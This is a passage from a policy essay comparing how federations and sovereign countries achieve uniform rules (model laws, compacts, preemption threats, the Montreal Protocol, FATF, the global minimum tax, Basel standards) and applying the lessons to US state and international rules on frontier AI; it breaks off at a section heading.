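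Selection can also bias adoption rates downward. If the Commission proposes many acts that states do not need, as Ribstein and Kobayashi found, its low average adoption rate understates how widely states could adopt an act they do need. Both biases are hard to measure because abandoned ideas leave few records.

Comparisons between methods have a further weakness because governments do not choose methods at random. Australian states refer a power when they already trust the Commonwealth with it, and Congress attaches a large grant when it cares about the result. Part of the good record of referrals must come from the agreement that made them possible. The table below gives each method's record. All entries except those for American model laws rest on a handful of schemes.

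| Method | Uptake | Time to wide adoption | Drift | Exit | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model law | None to all; usually partial | Seven years in a good case, often never | High, especially at revisions | Seldom formal; legislatures amend or ignore the text | Good on uptake, though the main study is from 1996 |
| Applied law | Eight of eight Australian jurisdictions for health workers, six of eight for trucks | About two years from the health agreement to its start | Low where amendments apply automatically | None from the health scheme | Fair; few schemes |
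| Referral | All six states for company law, five for industrial relations | One or two years once states agree | Very low, because there is one statute | None from company law since 2001 | Fair; the states agreed beforehand |
| Compact | Two states to fifty | Two years to more than fifteen | Low, but amendments can stall | One from the insurance compact, at least six from the tax compact | Weak; no full count of withdrawals |
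| Mutual recognition | Every Australian state for the 1992 scheme | About three years | No common text; states make exemptions instead | Rare | Fair in Australia, poor in the EU |
| Conditional grant | All fifty states for the drinking age, forty for Medicaid | Two months to four years under a penalty, nine years for forty states under the Medicaid offer | High in enforcement, as with the speed limit | Quick if the money stops and the rule is unpopular | Good, but only for a few famous cases |

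## What courts, open borders and the threat of central law contributed

Nearly every scheme in that table was between governments that already had a lot in common. The states of a federation share courts and an open market, and they receive money from the same central government, which can often legislate if they fail to agree. If the schemes succeeded mostly because of these conditions, the same methods will do worse without them. The Australian finding that the choice of legal method did not by itself explain lasting uniformity suggests that these conditions matter.

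### Agreeing under a superior

In the 1990s the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that people negotiate differently when they share a superior. Officials from two departments, for example, know that if they fail to agree, their minister can impose an answer that neither may like, so they tend to settle on terms the minister could accept. Scharpf called this negotiating in the shadow of hierarchy. In 2008 Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl applied the idea to industries that regulate themselves in Europe. They argued that firms cooperate more readily when legislators threaten to pass a law and seem able to do so.

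Member states are in a similar position when a central authority has the power to legislate. Suppose a state values its own law at 3 and a proposed common text at 2. Without a threat of central law, it keeps its own. Now suppose the centre threatens to legislate if the states fail to agree, and its law would be worth 0 to this state. If p is the chance that the centre carries out the threat, holding out is worth 3 × (1 − p) on average. When p is one in ten, holding out is worth 2.7, so the state still refuses the common text. Once p passes one in three, it does better to join.

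A credible threat of central law can still fail to make states agree. A state that expects to like the central law has a reason to wait for it, and if the centre is going to legislate whatever the states do, the states gain nothing by agreeing. The threat favours a common text only if the states can avert it by adopting one.

### Threats that states could avert

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission approved an act that gives electronic signatures the same legal force as ink ones. Congress was already working on its own statute, which President Bill Clinton signed on 30 June 2000. Under the federal rule, a court may not reject a contract merely because it is electronic. But a state can replace that rule by enacting the Commission's text unchanged, or by passing a law that is consistent with the federal statute and favours no particular technology.

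About twenty states had enacted the uniform act by the end of 2000, and Georgia became the 47th in 2009. Washington followed in 2020 and Illinois in 2021. New York, which has had its own statute since 1999, is the only state that has not enacted it.

Most of the first group had acted before Clinton signed the federal statute. They may have been reacting to the bills in Congress, or to companies that wanted to sell online. New York lost little by staying out, because the federal rule already protected electronic contracts there. The federal statute probably did more to discourage altered versions than to speed up adoption, since it could override a state's own exceptions.

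Canada tried the same approach with a costly duty. In 2016 the federal government told the provinces to put a price on carbon emissions, starting at C$10 a tonne in 2018 and rising to C$50 in 2022. Under a 2018 act, the federal government would impose its own price on any province without an adequate one, through a charge on fuel and a separate scheme for large industrial emitters. Quebec and British Columbia already had carbon prices and kept them. Ontario had just scrapped its emissions market, and Saskatchewan refused to set a price that met the federal standard. The federal fuel charge began in April 2019 in Ontario, Saskatchewan, Manitoba and New Brunswick.

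Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the act, and in March 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Richard Wagner relied on Parliament's power over matters of national concern that the provinces cannot deal with themselves. He reasoned that the provinces could agree on a minimum price, but any of them could leave the agreement, and one province's refusal could undermine the others' efforts and harm people outside its borders. This is very close to the Nevada problem. In dissent, Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe feared that Parliament could use the idea of minimum national standards to take over almost any provincial subject.

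The threat of federal carbon pricing led most provinces to set up their own systems for industrial emitters, which let them decide how much each plant paid and keep the revenue. It had the opposite effect on fuel, where premiers found it easier to let Ottawa levy an unpopular charge and then attack it. By July 2023 the federal fuel charge applied in eight of the ten provinces.

The federal government then gave way. In October 2023 it exempted heating oil for three years, and in March 2025 Mark Carney, on his first day as prime minister, cut the fuel charge to zero from 1 April. British Columbia had taxed carbon since 2008, before the backstop existed, but it also ended its consumer tax on 1 April. Saskatchewan stopped charging its industrial emitters too, although the federal backstop for industry formally remained. The backstop had held the provinces to a common minimum for six years, but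 it depended on the federal government's willingness to take the blame for the charge.

### A threat that states cannot avert

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would displace state AI laws whether or not the states agreed on a text. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Trahan's office, would bar states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers everything a developer does before release, including deciding whether a model is safe enough, so a state could not require the biological weapons test from the first section. States could still regulate the sale and use of AI products and enforce their general laws.

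The office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the draft would "federalize". In return, large developers would have to undergo outside audits every six months. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million a day. The audit requirement and the bar on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

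Industry, civil society groups and labour all objected to the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). State lawmakers again feared losing their powers, Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs an AI campaign group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor of state law into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it would override state law so broadly.

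The sponsors narrowed the bar and on 23 July introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules barred | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | New substantive duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports |
| Duration of the bar | Three years | No end date |
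| Developers that need outside audits | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |

The July bill's list of barred subjects does not obviously include requiring developers to run a test themselves. A state might still be able to require one if it did not demand the results or an outside tester, though a court could read the bill more broadly. It is also unclear whether the word "new" would spare the three existing state laws. The sponsors evidently want a single standard, since *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) promises to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

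In other respects the bill is stricter than any of the state laws. It would direct a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for safety plans, which SB 53 leaves to each company. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, had objected to the June draft but endorsed the new version, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the displacement of state safeguards and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

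The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January.

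#### One text, or faster laws?

The later state laws are more alike than the earlier ones, as we would expect if the federal threat had pushed states towards one text. New York moved to California's definitions, and Illinois copied them. But the timing makes it hard to credit Congress. New York's governor was pressing for California's text before Trump's order of December 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois legislature had already passed its bill when the June draft appeared. Neither federal version would let a state keep its law by adopting an agreed text, so neither gave states a reason to agree on one.

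The case that the threat made states legislate faster is slightly better. California enacted SB 53 three months after the Senate rejected the first attempt to stop state AI laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law a month after the federal draft listed it among the laws to be displaced. A state that acts first can influence the federal text. The June draft adopted the states' $500 million revenue threshold and their definition of catastrophic risk. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's two sponsors credited the states with serious work and argued that the risks cross state lines.

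Still, states had another reason to hurry. Bullock traces a sharp change in the AI debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Legislators also had grounds to doubt that Congress would act. According to a report on state AI laws by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, House Republican leaders considered putting a ban into the annual defence bill after the failure of 2025, but that failed too. Jung argued in June that no such measure would pass without a bipartisan compromise. Overall, the federal threat seems to have hurried some states, discouraged others, such as Virginia, and done little to get them to adopt one text.

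### Other things a federation supplies

Most federations have a common court, open internal borders, transfers from the central government, constant dealings between members and no easy way to leave. Because these features usually occur together, comparing federations cannot show how much each one contributes to uniform rules, but individual cases do show how they work.

When West Virginia broke away from Virginia during the Civil War, it promised to take on a fair share of the old state's debt, but it paid nothing for half a century. In 1915 the US Supreme Court set the amount at about $12.4 million, and the West Virginia legislature still did not pay. Three years later the Court declared that it could enforce the judgment and noted that Congress could legislate to help. The legislature provided the money in 1919, and the state cleared the debt in 1939. The Court's authority in this case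 depended partly on the central government's backing, whereas Germany's Constitutional Court put the broadcasting fee increase into force without such help.

Open borders make differences between laws more burdensome, which helps where everyone gains from a common rule. They can also destroy a rule that burdens businesses. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate allowed by its home state. South Dakota removed its limit on interest rates in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. Delaware soon passed a similar law, and other states loosened their limits to keep their banks. Much of the country ended up with roughly the same rule, no effective limit, without the states ever negotiating it.

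Money from the centre can keep states in an arrangement they tried to resist. In 1942 the Australian Commonwealth raised its income tax so high that the states could hardly add their own, and offered grants to those that stopped collecting theirs. Four states sued and lost. No state has levied an income tax since, and the states now depend on the Commonwealth for nearly half their revenue. This dependence helps explain why they take even fairly small payments seriously, such as those for competition reform.

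States that refuse one agreement still have to deal with the other states on other matters. The seven Swiss cantons that rejected HarmoS, the agreement on compulsory schooling, stayed in the conference of education ministers. They then worked with fourteen others on a common curriculum for German-speaking schools. It was finished in 2014, and all 21 cantons introduced it with local changes. The ministers got much of the uniformity they wanted through a looser arrangement. It is less clear that any canton joined because it feared retaliation on another subject.

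A state can rarely leave the federation. In April 1933 about two-thirds of voters in Western Australia backed secession. The state petitioned the British Parliament, which declined in 1935 to consider the request without the Commonwealth's support, and the movement faded. Western Australia has since stayed out of more national schemes than any other state, but it remains subject to the High Court and valid Commonwealth law. The other states can therefore tolerate a refusal to join a scheme on trucks or evidence, knowing that it will not lead to a break with the federation.

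### Rules that business wanted anyway

Some uniform laws spread with little central involvement. Every state adopted the Negotiable Instruments Law of 1896, on cheques and promissory notes, when few people thought Congress could regulate such ordinary transactions. Banks wanted it because a cheque written in one state might pass through several others. On this view, the threat of central law explains very little, and a text spreads if the firms that have to apply it find it useful.

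The Uniform Commercial Code, the usual example, fits this account only partly. In the late 1930s merchants backed a bill for a federal sales law, and that threat helped persuade the Uniform Law Commission to rewrite its old sales act, a project that grew into the code. But Pennsylvania did not enact the code until 1953, and most states waited until the 1960s, when no federal sales law was in prospect. Demand from banks and merchants therefore did more than the threat to get the code enacted.

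Business demand could bring the same kind of uniformity to frontier AI, because developers want to follow one rule. But a weak rule would satisfy them equally well. The Illinois law that OpenAI endorsed, for example, does not require any particular level of safety. Developers would probably not support a duty that could keep a finished model off the market, so its sponsors would need a central authority, a court or a large enough group of states to bring about uniformity, as the banks did for the commercial code.

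## The same methods between sovereign countries

Countries have to make common rules without most of the help that federations give their member states. No world legislature can step in if they fail to agree, the International Court of Justice can hear cases only between countries that accept its authority, and a government can leave most treaties by giving notice. Even so, some international rules change what governments and firms do. Four well-known regimes put very different amounts of pressure on countries that stay out or cheat.

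| Regime | What governments adopt | Who checks | What a country risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer (1987) | A treaty with limits and end dates | The parties, using each country's yearly data | Losing trade in those chemicals, if it stays outside |
| Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering (1989) | Recommendations, through their own laws | Visiting officials from other countries | A place on a public list that makes banks wary |
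| Global minimum tax on large companies (2021) | A model tax law | Other governments | Other countries collect the tax instead |
| Basel standards for banks (since 1988) | Rules made by their own regulators | Reviewers from other countries' regulators | A poor published grade |

### Shutting outsiders out of trade

By the mid-1980s scientists had linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, to damage in the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. A ban in some countries might only have moved the factories to others. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) therefore included a market-access condition. From 1990 each party had to ban imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 it had to ban exports to them. The parties later agreed on a list of products containing CFCs, such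 as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that would face a similar import ban. A country outside the treaty could be exempted from the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

The drafters added a minimum-participation clause. To take effect, the treaty needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. By the time the trade ban began, a country outside the treaty had already lost most of its possible customers and suppliers.

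Poorer countries had used few CFCs and had little reason to give them up. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got an extra ten years to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that covers the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund works much like the conditional grants a central government makes within a federation. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and none has left.

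The parties can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical without a new round of ratifications. They try to reach consensus first, but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The change normally binds all parties six months after the official notice. The original text only required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996. The 1992 adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

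Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. But under the trade ban, a party that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so governments have a reason to ratify. American states that ignore a revised model law face no such penalty.

Violations by treaty members have been harder to prevent. Russia openly missed the 1996 deadline and stopped making CFCs only at the end of 2000, after other governments had helped pay to close its plants. A later violation seems to have been hidden. In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although production should have stopped everywhere by 2010. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline* names insulation foam as the likely use.

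National reports had not revealed the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Scientists located much of it using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. About half of the illegal pollution came from eastern China, according to Science News. The Chinese government cracked down on producers after the findings, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used measurements from the same two stations to track what happened next. By 2019 global emissions were back to their average for 2008 to 2012, and about 60 per cent of the fall came from eastern China.

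The trade ban played no part in this, because China was a party. Publicity was enough, perhaps because the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting small illegal foam makers. Detection also depended on luck, since the two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Scientists could not fully account for the rest of the rise, and parts of the world had no station that could have detected it. Few other kinds of cheating leave a trace in the air.

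### Lists that make banks wary

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, publishes recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism. For example, it recommends that governments make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and that governments be able to find out who really owns a company. The recommendations are not a treaty. Each country writes its own law, as with a model law, but officials from other countries then inspect the result.

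The inspectors read the country's laws, visit the country and judge both the laws and how well they work in practice. FATF (2026) describes a network of more than 200 jurisdictions. Its latest round of evaluations started with Belgium and Malaysia, and in June 2026 its members adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye.

A country with serious gaps can go on the "grey list". Its government then commits to an action plan with deadlines, as FATF explains. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined the list in February 2026, bringing it to 22, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF updates regarding high-risk jurisdictions and jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). The worst cases, North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, are on the "black list". FATF calls on its members to check dealings with these countries more closely and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures, according to KnowYourCountry's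 *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 23 February 2024* (2024).

Most of the penalty for grey-listing comes from private banks, which ask more questions about payments to and from a listed country, charge more or stop dealing with its banks. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2021, estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of about 7.6 per cent of its annual output. The figure is uncertain because countries often have other problems when they are listed. Still, finance ministers plainly want their countries off the list. FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa in October 2025 after they finished their plans, and Algeria and Namibia the following June. *International cooperation*, a summary by the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA, reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo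 and Monaco have also come off, and that FATF was unhappy with Vietnam's slow progress.

The pressure works much less well on the countries that run the system. A bank in Singapore can refuse business from South Sudan more easily than it can stop dealing in dollars. No G7 country has been on either list. American law long made it easy to hide who owns a company. Congress passed an act in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which was most of the companies the act was aimed at. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia was on neither list in June 2026.

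### A tax that other countries can collect

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country. No country has to adopt the model rules, but those that do have to follow the common text, and the others have to accept that those countries apply them.

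Suppose a French group earns €100 million in country X, which taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings, the group owes a further €10 million to reach the minimum. Three rules decide who gets it:

- Country X can collect the €10 million itself with a domestic top-up tax.
- If X does not, France can collect it from the parent company under the income inclusion rule.
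- If France does not either, other countries where the group operates can share it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group pays €15 million in every case, so X's low rate no longer attracts it, and X gives away €10 million by refusing to collect. Once enough countries have joined, a government does better by applying the rule than by undercutting it, which reverses the incentive in the prisoner's dilemma of the first section. The design needs no court, and enforcing it doesn't hurt the countries that do so, because they gain revenue.

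The United States was able to resist the global minimum tax. In January 2025 the new Trump administration withdrew American support and threatened retaliatory taxes on countries that applied the rules to American profits, according to PKF. In June the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company, and Washington dropped its threat. RSM reports that 147 countries and territories accepted the arrangement on 5 January 2026. The stated reason for the exemption, according to Mayer Brown (2026), is that existing American law taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough.

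From 2026, American groups are exempt from the second and third rules but still owe domestic top-up taxes, as EY (2026) explains. They must also keep filing returns, and Grant Thornton notes that the exemption does not cover 2024 and 2025. The exemption's text does not name the United States. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements*, other countries with suitable taxes could qualify in principle, but in January only the United States did.

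Suppose an American group also earns €100 million in country X, taxed at 5 per cent. Before 2026, if X had no top-up tax, other countries could collect the missing €10 million from each group. Under the exemption, they can collect it only from the French one. If X hosts mostly American groups, it may gain by dropping its top-up tax and advertising the 5 per cent rate. The American minimum tax on foreign profits limits this gain, but it averages a group's income across countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

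Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, nevertheless preferred the deal to abandoning the tax. That seems right, because the interlocking rules still apply to European and Asian groups. But other countries could not enforce them against a country able to do more damage by retaliating than they stood to collect in tax.

### Bank standards backed by a grade

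The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. The standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until its regulator adopts them. Some of the benefit of adopting them goes to other countries, because a failed bank can bring down banks abroad. But a regulator that requires less capital helps its own banks compete.

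The Committee's consistency programme tracks whether members have adopted the rules on time and whether their local versions match the common text. Its reviewers publish one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. Britain got the second-highest grade for its rules on stable funding and large loans, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2014 reviewers gave the European Union the third grade, "materially non-compliant", for its capital rules, but no formal penalty followed.

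Basel Committee members completed the latest Basel III reforms in 2017 and agreed to start applying them in January 2023. One reform, the output floor, limits how much a bank can use its own risk models to reduce its capital requirement. In mid-2024, only about two-thirds of members expected to have most of the reforms in force that year, and the rest planned to follow in 2025, according to a statement reproduced in riskcompliance.biz's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024). In October 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) reported that the main credit-risk rules and the output floor were in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions. In March 2026, the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75 per cent had adopted the reforms in full or were about to.

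The largest members account for much of the delay. American regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would have raised the biggest banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent. The banks campaigned against it, and the regulators never finalised it. In January 2025 Britain put off its own rules until 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The European Union applied most of the reforms in 2025 but postponed the part on trading risk, partly for the same reason. The American delay thus spread to others, though each remained formally committed. The Basel record is still better than a pure prisoner's dilemma would suggest, because most regulators want sound banks anyway.

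### How often countries leave, and how often treaties work

These four regimes are prominent partly because they have some effect, so they are a poor guide to treaties in general. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after the Second World War, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member. Some of these withdrawals were routine, as when a government left an old labour convention because it had ratified the replacement.

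In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 572 unilateral treaty exits between 1945 and 2010, excluding coordinated withdrawals, compared with 74,255 ratifications. Schmidt estimated that in the seven years after an exit, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the country that had left, while countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. The effect was stronger after prominent exits, and after exits from security and economic treaties it extended to agreements on other subjects.

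A penalty of that size would discourage a careless exit but not one that saved a major industry a lot of money. As with compacts, the low rate of exit is weak evidence of commitment.

An easy exit from a treaty encourages countries to sign, and perhaps to accept heavier duties, because they can leave if it turns out badly. But it also makes other members less willing to spend money relying on the treaty. As a compromise, most exit clauses require advance notice, sometimes after a minimum number of years. The Montreal Protocol lets a country give a year's notice after four years of membership.

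*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review that they wrote with others, covering 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security mostly had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results, while arrangements for complaints, oversight or transparency showed no such association. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better.

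The review is a useful warning, but it does not show that the other treaties were worthless. Researchers have not studied many of them well, and a pooled average can hide a success like the phase-out of CFCs. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness as the Australian findings on national regulators, because governments tend to accept sanctions on subjects where they already want the rule to hold.

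### Why the widest treaties often ask for little

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) explains why a treaty may fail to bring in every country even if all countries keep their word. Nobody can force a country to join, and members can always renegotiate. A threat to abandon the treaty if one country leaves therefore works only if the remaining members would want to carry it out.

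The duty in the first section lowers each participant's payoff by 3 and raises every country's payoff by 2 for each participant. Two countries will both keep it, because if one leaves, the other will too, and both countries' payoffs will fall from 1 to 0.

A third country would get 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 by joining but 2 × 2 = 4 by staying out. The two members might threaten to give up the duty unless it joins, but carrying out the threat would lower each member's payoff from 1 to 0, so the third country can ignore the threat. Among fifty countries, two keep the duty and 48 do not. The total payoff is 2 × 1 + 48 × 4 = 194, against 4,850 if all fifty kept it.

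More generally, let *c* be the cost of the duty to each country that keeps it and *d* the benefit that it gives every country. If one of *N* members leaves, the other *N* − 1 will abandon the duty only if it is no longer worth keeping among themselves, which means *d*(*N* − 1) − *c* ≤ 0. So full participation can last only if

*N* ≤ 1 + *c*/*d*.

A treaty can keep the most members when the cost is large compared with the benefit, which is also when it achieves least. In Barrett's example, with a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, a treaty can keep 150 countries as members, but each gains only 150 − 149 = 1. If the cost fell to 3, each would gain 147 from full participation, but the treaty could keep only four members.

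The result depends on the strong assumptions that all countries are alike and that costs and benefits rise linearly. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that under more general conditions, large groups can be stable even when the potential gains are large. Barrett also allows for payments to reluctant countries and for penalties in other fields.

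Trade penalties matter most, because members can refuse an outsider's goods while still following the treaty themselves. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with discouraging countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, had no comparable threat. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

The ozone treaty was also an easier case than it looks. Barrett argues that the benefits of banning CFCs so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The treaty was needed mainly to win over poorer countries and stop production from moving. Copying its clauses might achieve much less where the balance of benefits and costs is less favourable.

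### Does good compliance mean much?

In the early 1990s the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that sanctions matter much less than theorists assume. They observed that governments mostly keep their treaties, although few treaties authorise sanctions and governments rarely use those that exist. When a country fails to comply, the usual causes are an ambiguous text, a lack of money or trained officials, or social and economic changes that the government cannot control. The remedy is to clarify the rule, provide help and make each country's conduct visible. Sanctions are expensive, and in practice only powerful countries can impose them, usually on weak ones.

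*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is generally good but disputes what this shows about cooperation. It describes a school board member who compares student orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they avoid those they expect to break.

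Downs and colleagues therefore want to know a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. Each could gain by raising its tariff again, until the other did the same. The threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

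Barrett points out that sanctions can also be rare because the threat works, since nobody has to carry out a threat that everyone believes. The low number of trade bans against countries outside the Montreal Protocol is therefore not evidence that the ban was unnecessary.

The four regimes give some support to each side. Money and advice helped Russia close its CFC plants, and publicity was enough to bring action in China. The view known as the managerial account fits governments that are willing to comply but lack the means or have not noticed what their firms are doing. It does not fit the American position on the minimum tax or the delays over bank capital. American officials understood both sets of rules and could have applied them, but they did not want to, and better reporting would not have changed their minds.

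Barrett's argument could partly settle the dispute. The worst a member can do by cheating is to act as if it had left, so a penalty strong enough to keep countries in the treaty should also make them comply. That argument assumes that every country can see what the others do. Illegal factories in eastern China made CFC-11 for about five years before anyone raised the alarm, and during that time no penalty could have deterred them unless they expected to be caught.

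## International rules for advanced AI, in force and proposed

Hidden cheating becomes a problem only once governments have made specific commitments, and they have made very few on advanced AI. Faveri and colleagues point to a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. A UN advisory body found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but no comprehensive global framework among them, according to Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the five instruments below, only the European Union's law can cost a developer money.

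| Instrument | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe framework convention | Not in force | Nobody yet; later, governments that ratify | No fine or trade penalty |
| EU AI Act | In force | Companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November | Nobody in law | Embarrassment |
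| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced in September | Nobody | None announced |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Made on 23 November | Nobody | None |

### A treaty waiting for members

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026 the Dutch government Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU and twenty countries as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

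The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so even if four more governments ratified in December, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

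Once in force, the convention will require governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party decides how to apply this to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention therefore adds very little for a company selling models in Europe. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints from commentators, when the convention opened for signature, that it lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes. Members will report to a conference of the parties, which cannot penalise them.

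### The EU AI Act outside Europe

The EU AI Act is the nearest thing to a binding international rule on frontier AI. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, and a developer based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

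These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of €600 million, while the three American state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can change the computing threshold without new legislation.

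The EU AI Act does not say what test result would make a model too dangerous to sell. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives more detail but lets developers set many of their own risk limits. Signing the code is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

The Act's reach depends on the size of the European market. Few developers would give up about 450 million potential customers, but a company can release a model later in Europe or keep its strongest model for internal use. Research before release and military systems largely fall outside the Act. The EU also faces American pressure. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

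### Paris, Shenzhen and New York

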